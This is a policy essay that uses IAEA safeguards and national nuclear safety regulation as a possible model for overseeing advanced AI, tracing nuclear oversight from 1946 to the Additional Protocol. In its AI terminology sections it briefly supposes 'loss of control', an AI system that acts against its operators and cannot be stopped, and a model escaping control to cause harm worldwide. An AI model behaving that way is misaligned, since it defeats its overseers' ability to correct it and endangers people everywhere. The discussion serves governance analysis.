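# International nuclear safeguards and national nuclear safety regulation as a model for governing AI

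## Three nuclear dangers and who oversees each

Civil nuclear energy has two systems of oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Each state is responsible for the safety of the reactors on its territory. Both systems operate inside the same plants. An IAEA inspector may seal a container of plutonium if the agency and the state have agreed on the use of seals, but cannot order the plant to repair a cooling pump.

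Some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for advanced artificial intelligence, in which an international body would verify commitments about security and national authorities would set safety rules. Judging that idea requires understanding the three dangers that nuclear oversight treats separately: a state that secretly builds a bomb, a plant that fails, and a thief or saboteur who gets in.

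The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets the limits on inspectors. It is the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspectors may not run any part of a facility or give instructions to its staff. If a measurement requires the operator to do something, the inspectors must request it. They must also avoid affecting the plant's safety and must follow its health and safety procedures.

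The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, does let the agency require health and safety measures and inspect for them, but only in projects it assists or arrangements where the parties ask it to apply safeguards, and only to the extent that these powers are relevant to the case. The 1972 model agreement confines safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that material does not go into nuclear explosives. Such an agreement does not make the agency the safety regulator of reactors that a state builds and runs itself.

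### Safeguards, safety and security

**Safeguards** are the accounting, inspections and analysis by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They address the danger of diversion, the deliberate and concealed transfer of material from a permitted use to a forbidden one. Their stated objective in the IAEA's model agreement is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The clearest reason for using inspectors from abroad is that the state itself is under suspicion, and a national regulator is part of the government whose honesty is in doubt.

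When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under the agency's Statute, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can only cut off assistance, ask for the return of material it has supplied, and suspend a member's privileges. Harsher penalties have to come from other states or the Security Council. Under the model agreement, the Board can also act without proof of a diversion if the agency cannot verify that none has taken place. The Security Council may follow a case well before any final verdict. For example, the Director General addressed the IAEA's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) to both the Board and the Council.

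**Nuclear safety** means preventing accidents at nuclear plants, where an accident is harm the operator did not intend, and limiting their effects. National regulators license plants, inspect them and can order repairs or a shutdown. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but under its Statute these bind only its own operations and those it assists, unless a state asks for them to apply more widely. Under a 1994 treaty, governments also meet to review one another's reports, but the treaty does not provide for inspectors.

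The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, in a war zone in Ukraine, gives an idea of how far the agency can go on safety without the power to command. In June 2026 the plant lost its external power supply for the tenth time. The repair was urgent because a nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its fuel even when its reactors are not running. According to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the General Conference in September that the agency had worked with Moscow and Kyiv to secure a seventh local truce around the plant so that repairs could go ahead. This was a considerable service, but it depended throughout on the consent of two governments at war. In the same speech Grossi spoke of continuing safeguards work in Iran and Syria, where the agency can point to treaty obligations.

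**Nuclear security** is the protection of nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage by outsiders or disloyal employees. The IAEA's glossary of safety and security terms defines it through criminal or intentional *unauthorised* acts. A government that orders its own engineers to divert plutonium has authorised the act, so the case belongs to safeguards. The glossary therefore places the security of material for reasons of non-proliferation outside both the agency's safety standards and its nuclear security guidance.

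The line between safety and security is much less clear. The same glossary states that there is no exact distinction, because security concerns deliberate acts while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever its cause. A sabotaged pump and a worn-out pump can lead to the same release of radioactive material. Access controls, plant engineering and emergency plans protect against both.

| | Safeguards | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
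|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A state diverts material to weapons | An accident releases radiation | Someone steals material or sabotages a plant |
| Who sets the rules | The IAEA and the state, by agreement | The state, with IAEA standards as guidance | The state, within treaty duties |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | The national regulator, with peer review by other states or operators | The national authority, with foreign advisers on request |
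| What follows a failure | The IAEA Board demands correction and reports to the Security Council | The national regulator orders repairs or closes the plant | National authorities impose penalties and prosecute; the state warns others at risk |

### Protection against theft is national too

Governments chose to keep the protection of plutonium against thieves a national task, even though a careless state puts its neighbours at risk. Material stolen in one country could end up in a bomb in another.

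The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states began to sign in March 1980 and which entered into force in February 1987. Its original text, as given in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), sets specific levels of protection only for material in international transport. A state may not export nuclear material until it has assurances that the shipment will be protected at those levels. More dangerous material requires more protection. Escorts must keep the most sensitive category under constant surveillance and stay in close communication with armed or other response forces. In the IAEA's current scheme, that category begins at two kilograms of plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. These thresholds apply to material that gives an absorbed dose of no more than one gray per hour at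 one metre without shielding.

The convention's rules on crime and cooperation covered material that stayed within one country, but its protection levels did not. The text expressly preserves each state's sovereign rights over domestic use, storage and transport. As a result, the treaty set a minimum level of protection for plutonium being shipped to another country, but none for the same plutonium in domestic storage.

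States closed much of that gap with an amendment in July 2005. It extends the convention to domestic material and to nuclear facilities, and it obliges each party to set up a legal framework, a competent authority, and a system of licensing, inspection and sanctions. The authority should be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The amendment's text, published by the UK government as *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), lists twelve principles for national systems. One is defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that an intruder must overcome in turn. But states need to apply the principles only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and the first principle is that responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely with that State". Each state carries out the required inspections of its own operators.

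The convention's international provisions mostly concern criminal law and warnings. Each party must make theft and other listed offences punishable, and must either extradite a suspect found on its territory or submit the case for prosecution. Parties must also tell the countries concerned about stolen material and help to recover it. Under the amended text, a state where sabotage takes place must inform other states likely to be affected by the radiation, but only "if in its view" there are any. This leaves the judgement to the government with the most reason to be embarrassed by the sabotage. No party has to share information that would endanger its own security.

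Even these modest additions came into force only in May 2016, nearly eleven years after the amendment was adopted. Two thirds of the convention's parties had to ratify it first, and it binds only the states that have done so. In 2025 the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* counted 165 parties to the convention, of which 138 had joined the amendment. The agency describes the two texts as the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civil nuclear material and facilities.

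The IAEA sends experts to review guards, fences and computer defences through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). These missions began in the mid-1990s and take place only when a government requests one. The host chooses which of five subjects the team will examine, including national regulations, transport arrangements and computer security. The team gives its recommendations in confidence, and makes a follow-up visit only if the government asks for one. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), more than 60 countries have hosted a mission. That is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, though far short of the convention's membership.

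The agency also reports that the missions have led to tangible improvements. Outsiders can do little to check this, because the findings are confidential and even the agency's database of good practices is open only to contacts whom governments designate. A decent argument for the secrecy is that a public list of weak points in a plant's defences would help thieves. But it also means that a state's neighbours must largely take its nuclear security on trust, which they need not do for its declarations of plutonium.

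### The same words in AI

The vocabulary causes confusion when it moves from one field to another, and its meaning varies even within the nuclear field. *Safeguards*, an entry in an American regulatory glossary, first gives the word a domestic sense, which covers a plant's own accounting for material together with its guards and security equipment, and then gives the IAEA's sense of verifying promises of peaceful use. An American plant manager and an IAEA inspector may therefore mean different things by the word.

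The word "security" is confusing in proposals for AI. An "international security agreement" on AI usually forbids states or companies from secretly building, using or passing on certain systems. Checking compliance with such an agreement, called security verification here, corresponds to nuclear *safeguards*. Protecting an AI company's computers against spies and thieves corresponds to nuclear *security*. Safety assessment, the AI counterpart of reactor regulation, means judging whether a permitted model is acceptably unlikely to cause unintended harm or enable misuse. It matches nuclear safety only loosely, because misuse is deliberate.

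Five more terms come up throughout the debate.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, explain a medical result and help to plan a cyberattack. A model at the frontier one year may be commonplace a year or two later, whereas plutonium's status does not change in this way.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run models, measured in chips or in the number of arithmetic operations a task takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, usually in big data centres. Of all the ingredients of AI, these chips most resemble nuclear material because they are physical objects that people can count, although counting them does not reveal what they have been computing.

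*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. Because weights are stored as a computer file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Nuclear accounting, which looks for material missing from an inventory, would not detect such a theft.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can give serious help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Testers may give the model relevant tasks, or compare how well people do with and without its help. A national regulator might want the result before allowing a model's release, while an international inspector might use it to find out whether a state has built something it promised not to build.

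*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This counts as an accident under the nuclear definition because the operators did not intend the harm. But a foreign government whose networks are attacked may be unable to tell whether another state ordered the attack or lost control of its own AI system.

### What the nuclear template assumes

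Under the nuclear model, an international body verifies that states do not make weapons, while each state regulates safety. The question is how much of this model, if any, could be applied to AI.

Governments dislike foreign officials judging their industries, but they may put up with inspectors whose task is narrow. The IAEA's model agreement makes many concessions to that dislike. The agency must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, must protect commercial secrets, and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. States would have found it harder to accept a body with authority over every aspect of running their power plants. Governments may accept only a narrow mandate for AI as well, because the leading companies guard their methods closely and governments see the technology as a source of military strength.

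But the template depends on two conditions. The first is that security verification and safety assessment can be kept separate, as they mostly can in a nuclear plant. Inspectors can weigh and sample plutonium without judging whether the reactor is well run, and a well-run plant may still be supplying a bomb programme. With AI, it is less clear that the two rely on different facts. If an agreement forbids models with certain abilities, someone has to test for those abilities, and a safety regulator may rely on the same tests.

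The other condition is that accidents mainly affect the home state. Leaving reactor safety to national regulators makes sense to the extent that the people nearest the plant would suffer most from its failure, because their government then has a strong reason to prevent it. This was never wholly true of reactors, which is why states have a duty to warn other countries of radiation after sabotage. It could be entirely untrue of AI. A model that escapes its operators' control could do damage on every continent, while the profits from building it and the power to regulate it remain in one country. An international inspectorate confined to security would then have no authority over the worst accidents, however well it did its own job.

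## 1946–1961: International ownership fails and an agency with two unequal powers is founded

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the first serious plan for overseeing nuclear energy. An international authority would have owned or run every plant that could help to make a bomb, and governments would have kept the less dangerous activities under licence from the authority. The plan did not divide oversight between international inspectors and national regulators.

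### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, which asked five consultants to study the problem. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority and chaired the group; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb; and three industrial executives. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They unanimously rejected the obvious solution, a treaty banning atomic weapons and a corps of inspectors to check that states complied.

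Their argument started from the fact that most of the work needed to produce atomic energy for peaceful use is also needed to produce a bomb. A state could build a uranium plant in good faith and change its mind later, so inspectors would have to verify its intentions. Every government would know that its neighbours could do this, and the suspicion would give it a motive for secret work.

Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they did not understand. An agency that did no research would fall behind. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job that was largely auditing and looking for bad faith. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for uranium enrichment would need 300 inspectors. Foreign inspectors would have to question staff of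 every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

Barnard and colleagues still thought inspection vital, but they wanted to reduce what needed inspecting by having an international authority carry out the dangerous activities itself. These included producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. If no state could lawfully run an enrichment plant, finding a national one would prove a violation, and nobody would need to work out what it was for. The scheme looked feasible because uranium was needed for any chain reaction, so the authority could start by controlling one raw material.

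Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed a version of this to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage all plants making fissile material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Baruch added a demand that violators be punished swiftly, with no UN veto to protect them. He reasoned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants on its own soil might have a bomb within twelve months.

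In this speech, "dangerous" means dangerous to world security. Research reactors could stay in national hands because they were of little use for bombs, regardless of any risk to people living nearby. The authority would presumably have had to prevent accidents in the plants it ran, but preventing accidents was not the reason for giving it the plants.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that states first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. Baruch wanted the controls working before the United States gave up anything. Each order favoured the country proposing it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that America would lose nearly all its advantages once the plan was in full operation, but Acheson's covering letter left the US government to decide when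 to stop making bombs.

David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) gives the fullest account of Soviet motives. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for over two decades, so he writes partly as a witness and with some loyalty to the institution. According to Fischer, Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme within days of Hiroshima and would never have handed such power to a body that the West would probably lead. He adds that the Soviet Union found the loss of its veto especially objectionable.

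Soviet papers support the view that the disagreement was about more than the plan's wording. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. A softer clause on punishment would probably not have persuaded them to agree.

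In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed international inspection of nuclear programmes that states would continue to run themselves. Fischer points out that this closely resembled the system most of the world accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies rejected the Soviet proposal as inadequate. By the end of 1949 the UN commission had stopped work after about 200 sessions, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

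### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan, in which an agency would hold fissile material and natural uranium contributed by the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful use. He recommended the plan partly because it could begin without first getting every country to accept a worldwide inspection system. As the nuclear powers contributed more, the material available for bombs was supposed to shrink.

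Eisenhower's proposal that nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency never reduced their weapons stockpiles. According to Fischer, the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700. The part of the proposal that survived was an exchange in which countries would get help with nuclear technology and promise not to use that help for weapons.

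The suppliers had mixed reasons for offering this. American companies feared losing markets to the British and Canadians, and politicians feared losing Asia to Soviet offers of reactors. Officials also believed that the technology would spread whatever they did. Fischer recounts that John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country should abandon the policy, given grave doubts that safeguards would work, and answered no. The American view was that if the United States withdrew, suppliers who worried less about diversion would take its place. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, is less charitable in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describing Atoms for Peace as also an attempt to legitimise a risky technology, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the emerging world order.

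Molotov objected at first that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. His concern was valid, and the American negotiators could reply only that ways could be found to prevent it. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955, after the United States had announced that it would go ahead regardless. Soviet diplomats then generally tried to keep the agency's responsibilities and budget small.

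Recipient countries wanted the technology with fewer conditions. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, saw nuclear energy as a short cut to prosperity. He opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which India planned to use in a reactor of its own, because they would favour countries with their own uranium over those that had to import it. Several developing countries compared the proposed controls to neo-colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, also opposed safeguards on natural uranium.

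### What the Statute says

Twelve states drafted the agency's founding treaty in Washington in early 1956. A conference of 82 states approved it that October, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) creates the two functions in neighbouring clauses. Article III.A.5 authorises safeguards to ensure that whatever the agency supplies or supervises does not "further any military purpose". Article III.A.6 authorises safety standards for the agency's own operations and those it assists. Beyond these cases, the agency can apply safeguards or safety standards only at the request of a state or of the parties to an arrangement between states. A member that took no help and made no request therefore had no obligation to the agency to accept safeguards or comply with safety standards.

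Article XII gives both jobs to the same inspectors. In an agency project, the IAEA may examine a reactor's design and approve it on three grounds: that it will not serve a military purpose, that it meets health and safety standards, and that it allows safeguards to work. The inspectors may have access at all times to all the places, data and people they need to account for the material and to check that the state is keeping its promises on both safety and weapons.

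The procedure that can bring a breach before the UN Security Council also covers "any non-compliance", without distinguishing between types of breach. Read literally, it could send a state to the Council for ignoring the agency's radiation rules in an assisted reactor, just as it could for diverting its plutonium.

This is a remarkable power, but India had secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to the particular project or arrangement. Article II of the Statute, which sets out the agency's objectives, also treats the two functions differently. It requires the agency to promote atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve military ends, but it does not mention preventing accidents.

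Thailand proposed the wording that lets a single state request safeguards on its own activities. The proposal came late, and Fischer thinks the United States inspired it. Some delegates found it naive because they thought no sensible government would ask to be inspected. Yet the clause became a legal basis for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The safety clause contains the same wording, but the treaty did not oblige any state to use it.

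### Separate rules for safety and safeguards

The Board then wrote a separate set of rules for each function. The safety rules came first, in March 1960. *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (IAEA, 1960, INFCIRC/18) covers operations the agency assists that may create a radiation hazard. A state can use its own standards if the agency finds them equally effective, and it must report excessive radiation exposures and waste disposal every year. It must notify the agency within 48 hours of a "major incident", which means an exposure above 12 rem (a unit of radiation dose) or a fault that might cause one.

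The agency could demand additional safety measures, so within its narrow remit it had some of the powers of a regulator. But the rules allowed at most two routine inspections a year, and none for operations with small amounts of radioactivity. Further visits required a major incident or an instruction from the Board. The state was responsible for safety measures, and the agency accepted no liability.

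The IAEA's *Development of International Standards and Codes* (1961) lists reasons for setting standards internationally, and the first is that an accident might affect people outside the country where it happens. That reason supports applying the standards to every reactor near a border. Under the Statute, however, a neighbouring state could not ask for them to be applied. Only the state with the reactor could, unless it had accepted the agency's help or agreed to the standards in an arrangement with other states.

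Much of the agency's early safety work was therefore a service. In 1958 six Yugoslav scientists received heavy doses of radiation during an experiment at Vinča. The agency later organised a reconstruction of the accident. Britain lent heavy water for it, and an American team made the measurements. The IAEA (1960) published estimated doses of 207 to 436 rad, many times the level that counted as a major incident. The agency also reviewed the safety of individual reactors, including one at Petten in the Netherlands, and published manuals for small laboratories that had no other source of advice.

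Safeguards caused a much bigger fight. A working group that included Soviet, Indian and American experts prepared a draft in February 1960, and the agency's General Conference debated it that September. The Conference voted 43 to 19, with two abstentions, to send the rules back to the Board for use. India, Indonesia, Ghana, Yugoslavia and several Soviet allies voted against. The United States, which had no legal duty to accept inspection, offered to open four of its own reactors if the system came into operation.

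The Board approved the final rules in January 1961. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), or INFCIRC/26, describes a method that is still recognisable. The agency examines a plant's design, the state keeps records and submits reports, and inspectors audit the records and measure the material. A state must report unusual losses within 48 hours. The agency's power also depended on consent here, because the rules bound a state only once it had signed a specific agreement containing them.

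The system was modest. It covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, their nuclear material, and small research facilities, but not mines. According to the IAEA, the draft rules allowed at most one routine inspection a year for a two-megawatt research reactor and six for a 100-megawatt power reactor fuelled with natural uranium. The consultants of 1946 had thought a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, though the 1961 rules had no procedures for plants of that type.

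"Diversion" in these rules meant using items supplied by the agency for a military purpose, or breaking another agreed condition on their use. It did not cover a secret programme that a state built without help. The Statute let the agency judge a design on military use, the practicability of safeguards, and health and safety. The 1961 rules, INFCIRC/26, dropped health and safety, so an inspector working under them had no reason to ask whether a reactor was safe.

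### Few projects to regulate

Both sets of rules assumed that countries would get their reactors and fuel through the agency, but few did. Fischer explains that many members of the US Congress preferred to supply partners directly so that they could choose who received American material. Buyers generally found a commercial contract with the manufacturer simpler and no more expensive. By the end of 1959 the United States had concluded nuclear agreements with 42 countries.

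The American agreements offered a way around this problem for safeguards, since most of them provided for the IAEA to take over the checking eventually. At the 1960 conference Japan, Brazil, Norway and others announced talks on this transfer, and during the 1960s requests for the IAEA to take over became the usual way of bringing safeguards into force. Suppliers had an interest in asking because they did not want their uranium made into a bomb that could be used against them. They had less to lose from an accident in a customer's reactor, which may be one reason why safety rules did not spread in the same way.

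Röhrlich observes that the nuclear rules that took effect were the ones states would agree to, even where stricter ones were available. States kept agreeing to more safeguards. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) extended the IAEA's system to reactors of 100 megawatts and above, but the agency could still insist on safety only if it had assisted the plant or the state had asked it to.

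## 1968–2026: How safeguards became intrusive, and where they stop

Until 1968, most countries accepted safeguards one purchase at a time, usually because the supplier of a reactor or its fuel insisted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It required countries that joined without nuclear weapons to replace these separate deals with safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. It contains no comparable requirement for reactor safety.

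### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control anywhere. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though nobody inspects whether they do.

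West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would slow down their plants and leak their methods while American and British competitors went uninspected. A committee of the IAEA's Board negotiated the 1972 model agreement with these worries in mind. The agreement forbids inspectors to give orders in a plant, and specialists know it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency calls agreements of this type "comprehensive" because they cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it.

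The agreement aims for timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". That last phrase lets the agency raise the alarm when a bomb's worth of material is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, without having to find a bomb or prove that anyone intended to build one. The agreement leaves one gap, since a state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling submarines.

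The agency defined "significant" and "timely" numerically. Uranium-235, in the table, is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the agency aims to detect diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
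| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The times roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The quantities allow for waste during manufacture, so they exceed the minimum a bomb can contain. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long called the eight-kilogram figure too high.

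### From declaration to referral

As under the 1961 rules, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA and gives it the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the actual building. The agency and the state then divide the plant into "material balance areas" and choose the points where the operator will measure what enters and leaves.

At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything on hand and closes the balance:

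material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the instruments were perfect and the operator honest, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. It almost never is, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and because plutonium and uranium stick to pipes and filters.

Inspectors test the operator's figures by comparing the plant's books with the state's reports, counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for analysis. On routine inspections they may enter only agreed "strategic points". They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced.

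The model agreement also caps inspectors' time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with an annual throughput of 8,000 kilograms could face about 2,700 inspector-days a year. The agreement counts 300 inspector-days as one working year, so this is equivalent to about nine full-time inspectors.

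Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. If an inspector measures a container and seals it, and the seal is still intact months later, nobody has to measure the container again. Cameras record movements around spent-fuel ponds and loading doors. Inspectors call the result "continuity of knowledge". An operator can still cut a seal or cover a lens, but the inspectors will find out and have to measure the material again.

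Analysts in Vienna evaluate all of this, and once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. If the figures do not add up, the agency first asks the state to explain. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, the case can go to the Board and from there to the Security Council.

### What the accounts of a large plant can miss

The accounting works well for items that people can count, such as fuel rods, but much less well for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium.

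Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. For plants of this kind, the IAEA has used an expected accuracy of 1 per cent of throughput, as the standard error of the yearly balance. At 8 tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms. Even if nobody took anything, the balance would be off by more than that, up or down, about one year in three.

The inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat a shortfall as an alarm. If they are willing to accuse an honest operator in 5 per cent of years, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. But a true loss of exactly 132 kilograms would cross it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

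(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. A state that took only eight kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than one that took nothing. To detect eight kilograms reliably, the plant would have to measure its yearly throughput to within about 0.03 per cent.

Closing the balance every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. A month's throughput is about 667 kilograms, and with the same 1 per cent error they could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms. But running the test twelve times a year gives an honest operator a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Bringing that risk back down to 5 per cent raises the smallest monthly loss they could reliably detect to about 28.5 kilograms.

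A slow theft is harder to catch, because a state could take a significant quantity in a year by removing less than 700 grams a month. If the monthly measurement errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the smallest loss detectable over a year falls from 264 to about 76 kilograms. If a badly calibrated instrument causes the errors, they add up in the same direction every month, and the extra balances don't lower the yearly figure.

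For this reason the agency does not rely on accounts alone at such plants. Inspectors check the pipework during construction, monitor the levels in the tanks and watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. Once finished cans are sealed, nobody has to measure the plutonium in them again, so it drops out of the calculation. These measures make theft much harder to hide, but nobody can express their value in kilograms, and they protect only against routes the inspectors have thought of.

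In 2003, for example, Japan's government reported that the older and smaller plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium over about 25 years. Officials attributed it to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much the incoming fuel had contained. Nobody has shown that any was diverted, but the material balance alone could not have shown whether any was.

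### Iraq, 1991

The accounts cover only what a state declares. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium in place. But Iraqi scientists were working on undeclared enrichment in other buildings on the site and at plants elsewhere in the country.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave IAEA teams the right to go anywhere in the country, a right no safeguards agreement had given them. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment that used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The inspectors later found that Iraq had also worked on centrifuges and bomb design.

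The United States had used the magnetic method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Experts had stopped thinking about a method they understood well, whereas the consultants of 1946 had worried about methods that inspectors did not understand.

Iraq had also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors. Inspections were about six months apart, and the war interrupted the work. The episode is a reason to inspect frequently, even in a state that has always accounted for its nuclear material.

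INFCIRC/153 had arguably given the agency more power than it used. The agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material, including material a state fails to declare, and it allows "special inspections" when the agency lacks the information it needs. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to hold them.

North Korea soon tested that right. Analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites thought to hold waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council, which did not force the sites open. In 2006, North Korea, which by then considered itself outside the treaty, exploded a nuclear device.

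### The Additional Protocol

The agency needed a way to look for undeclared nuclear work before a crisis. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state may add to its comprehensive safeguards agreement.

Besides its nuclear material, a state under the protocol must declare its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of listed equipment. A secret enrichment plant needs people, parts and uranium ore, so the wider declaration gives analysts more places to look for inconsistencies.

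Inspectors can also go to more places at shorter notice. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already on a nuclear site they can ask to enter any building there with two hours' notice or less. But the protocol forbids them to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can arrange "managed access", for instance by covering equipment that would reveal commercial secrets.

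Environmental sampling is probably the most powerful addition. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how highly enriched the uranium is or whether someone separated plutonium. Removing every particle from a building is very hard. The method shows what kind of work took place but not how much material it produced, so it complements accountancy, which tracks the amount of material but not the kind of work.

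The new information also changed how the agency plans its work. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff identify the technically plausible paths by which a given state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a path as near-term if the state could complete it within two years, and as long-term if it would take five years or more. The agency does the most checking on short paths and on those that involve the most sensitive material.

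By mid-2025 the agency had written or updated such plans for 45 states. Russia and some other states had objected in earlier years that judging each state separately would let politics influence the results. The agency addresses this objection with a standard procedure that uses the same model of a secret plant and the same processing times for every state. The system is now more intrusive in what inspectors may ask and where they may go, but for almost all states the new plans left the expected number of visits unchanged or reduced it.

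### What the agency can conclude

For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. Not all of these were inspections in the strict sense, since the total also takes in visits to check plant designs. The conclusions varied a good deal with the type of agreement:

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
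| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol in force | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol in force | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated protocol for states with little material | 15 | None |
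| Limited to particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
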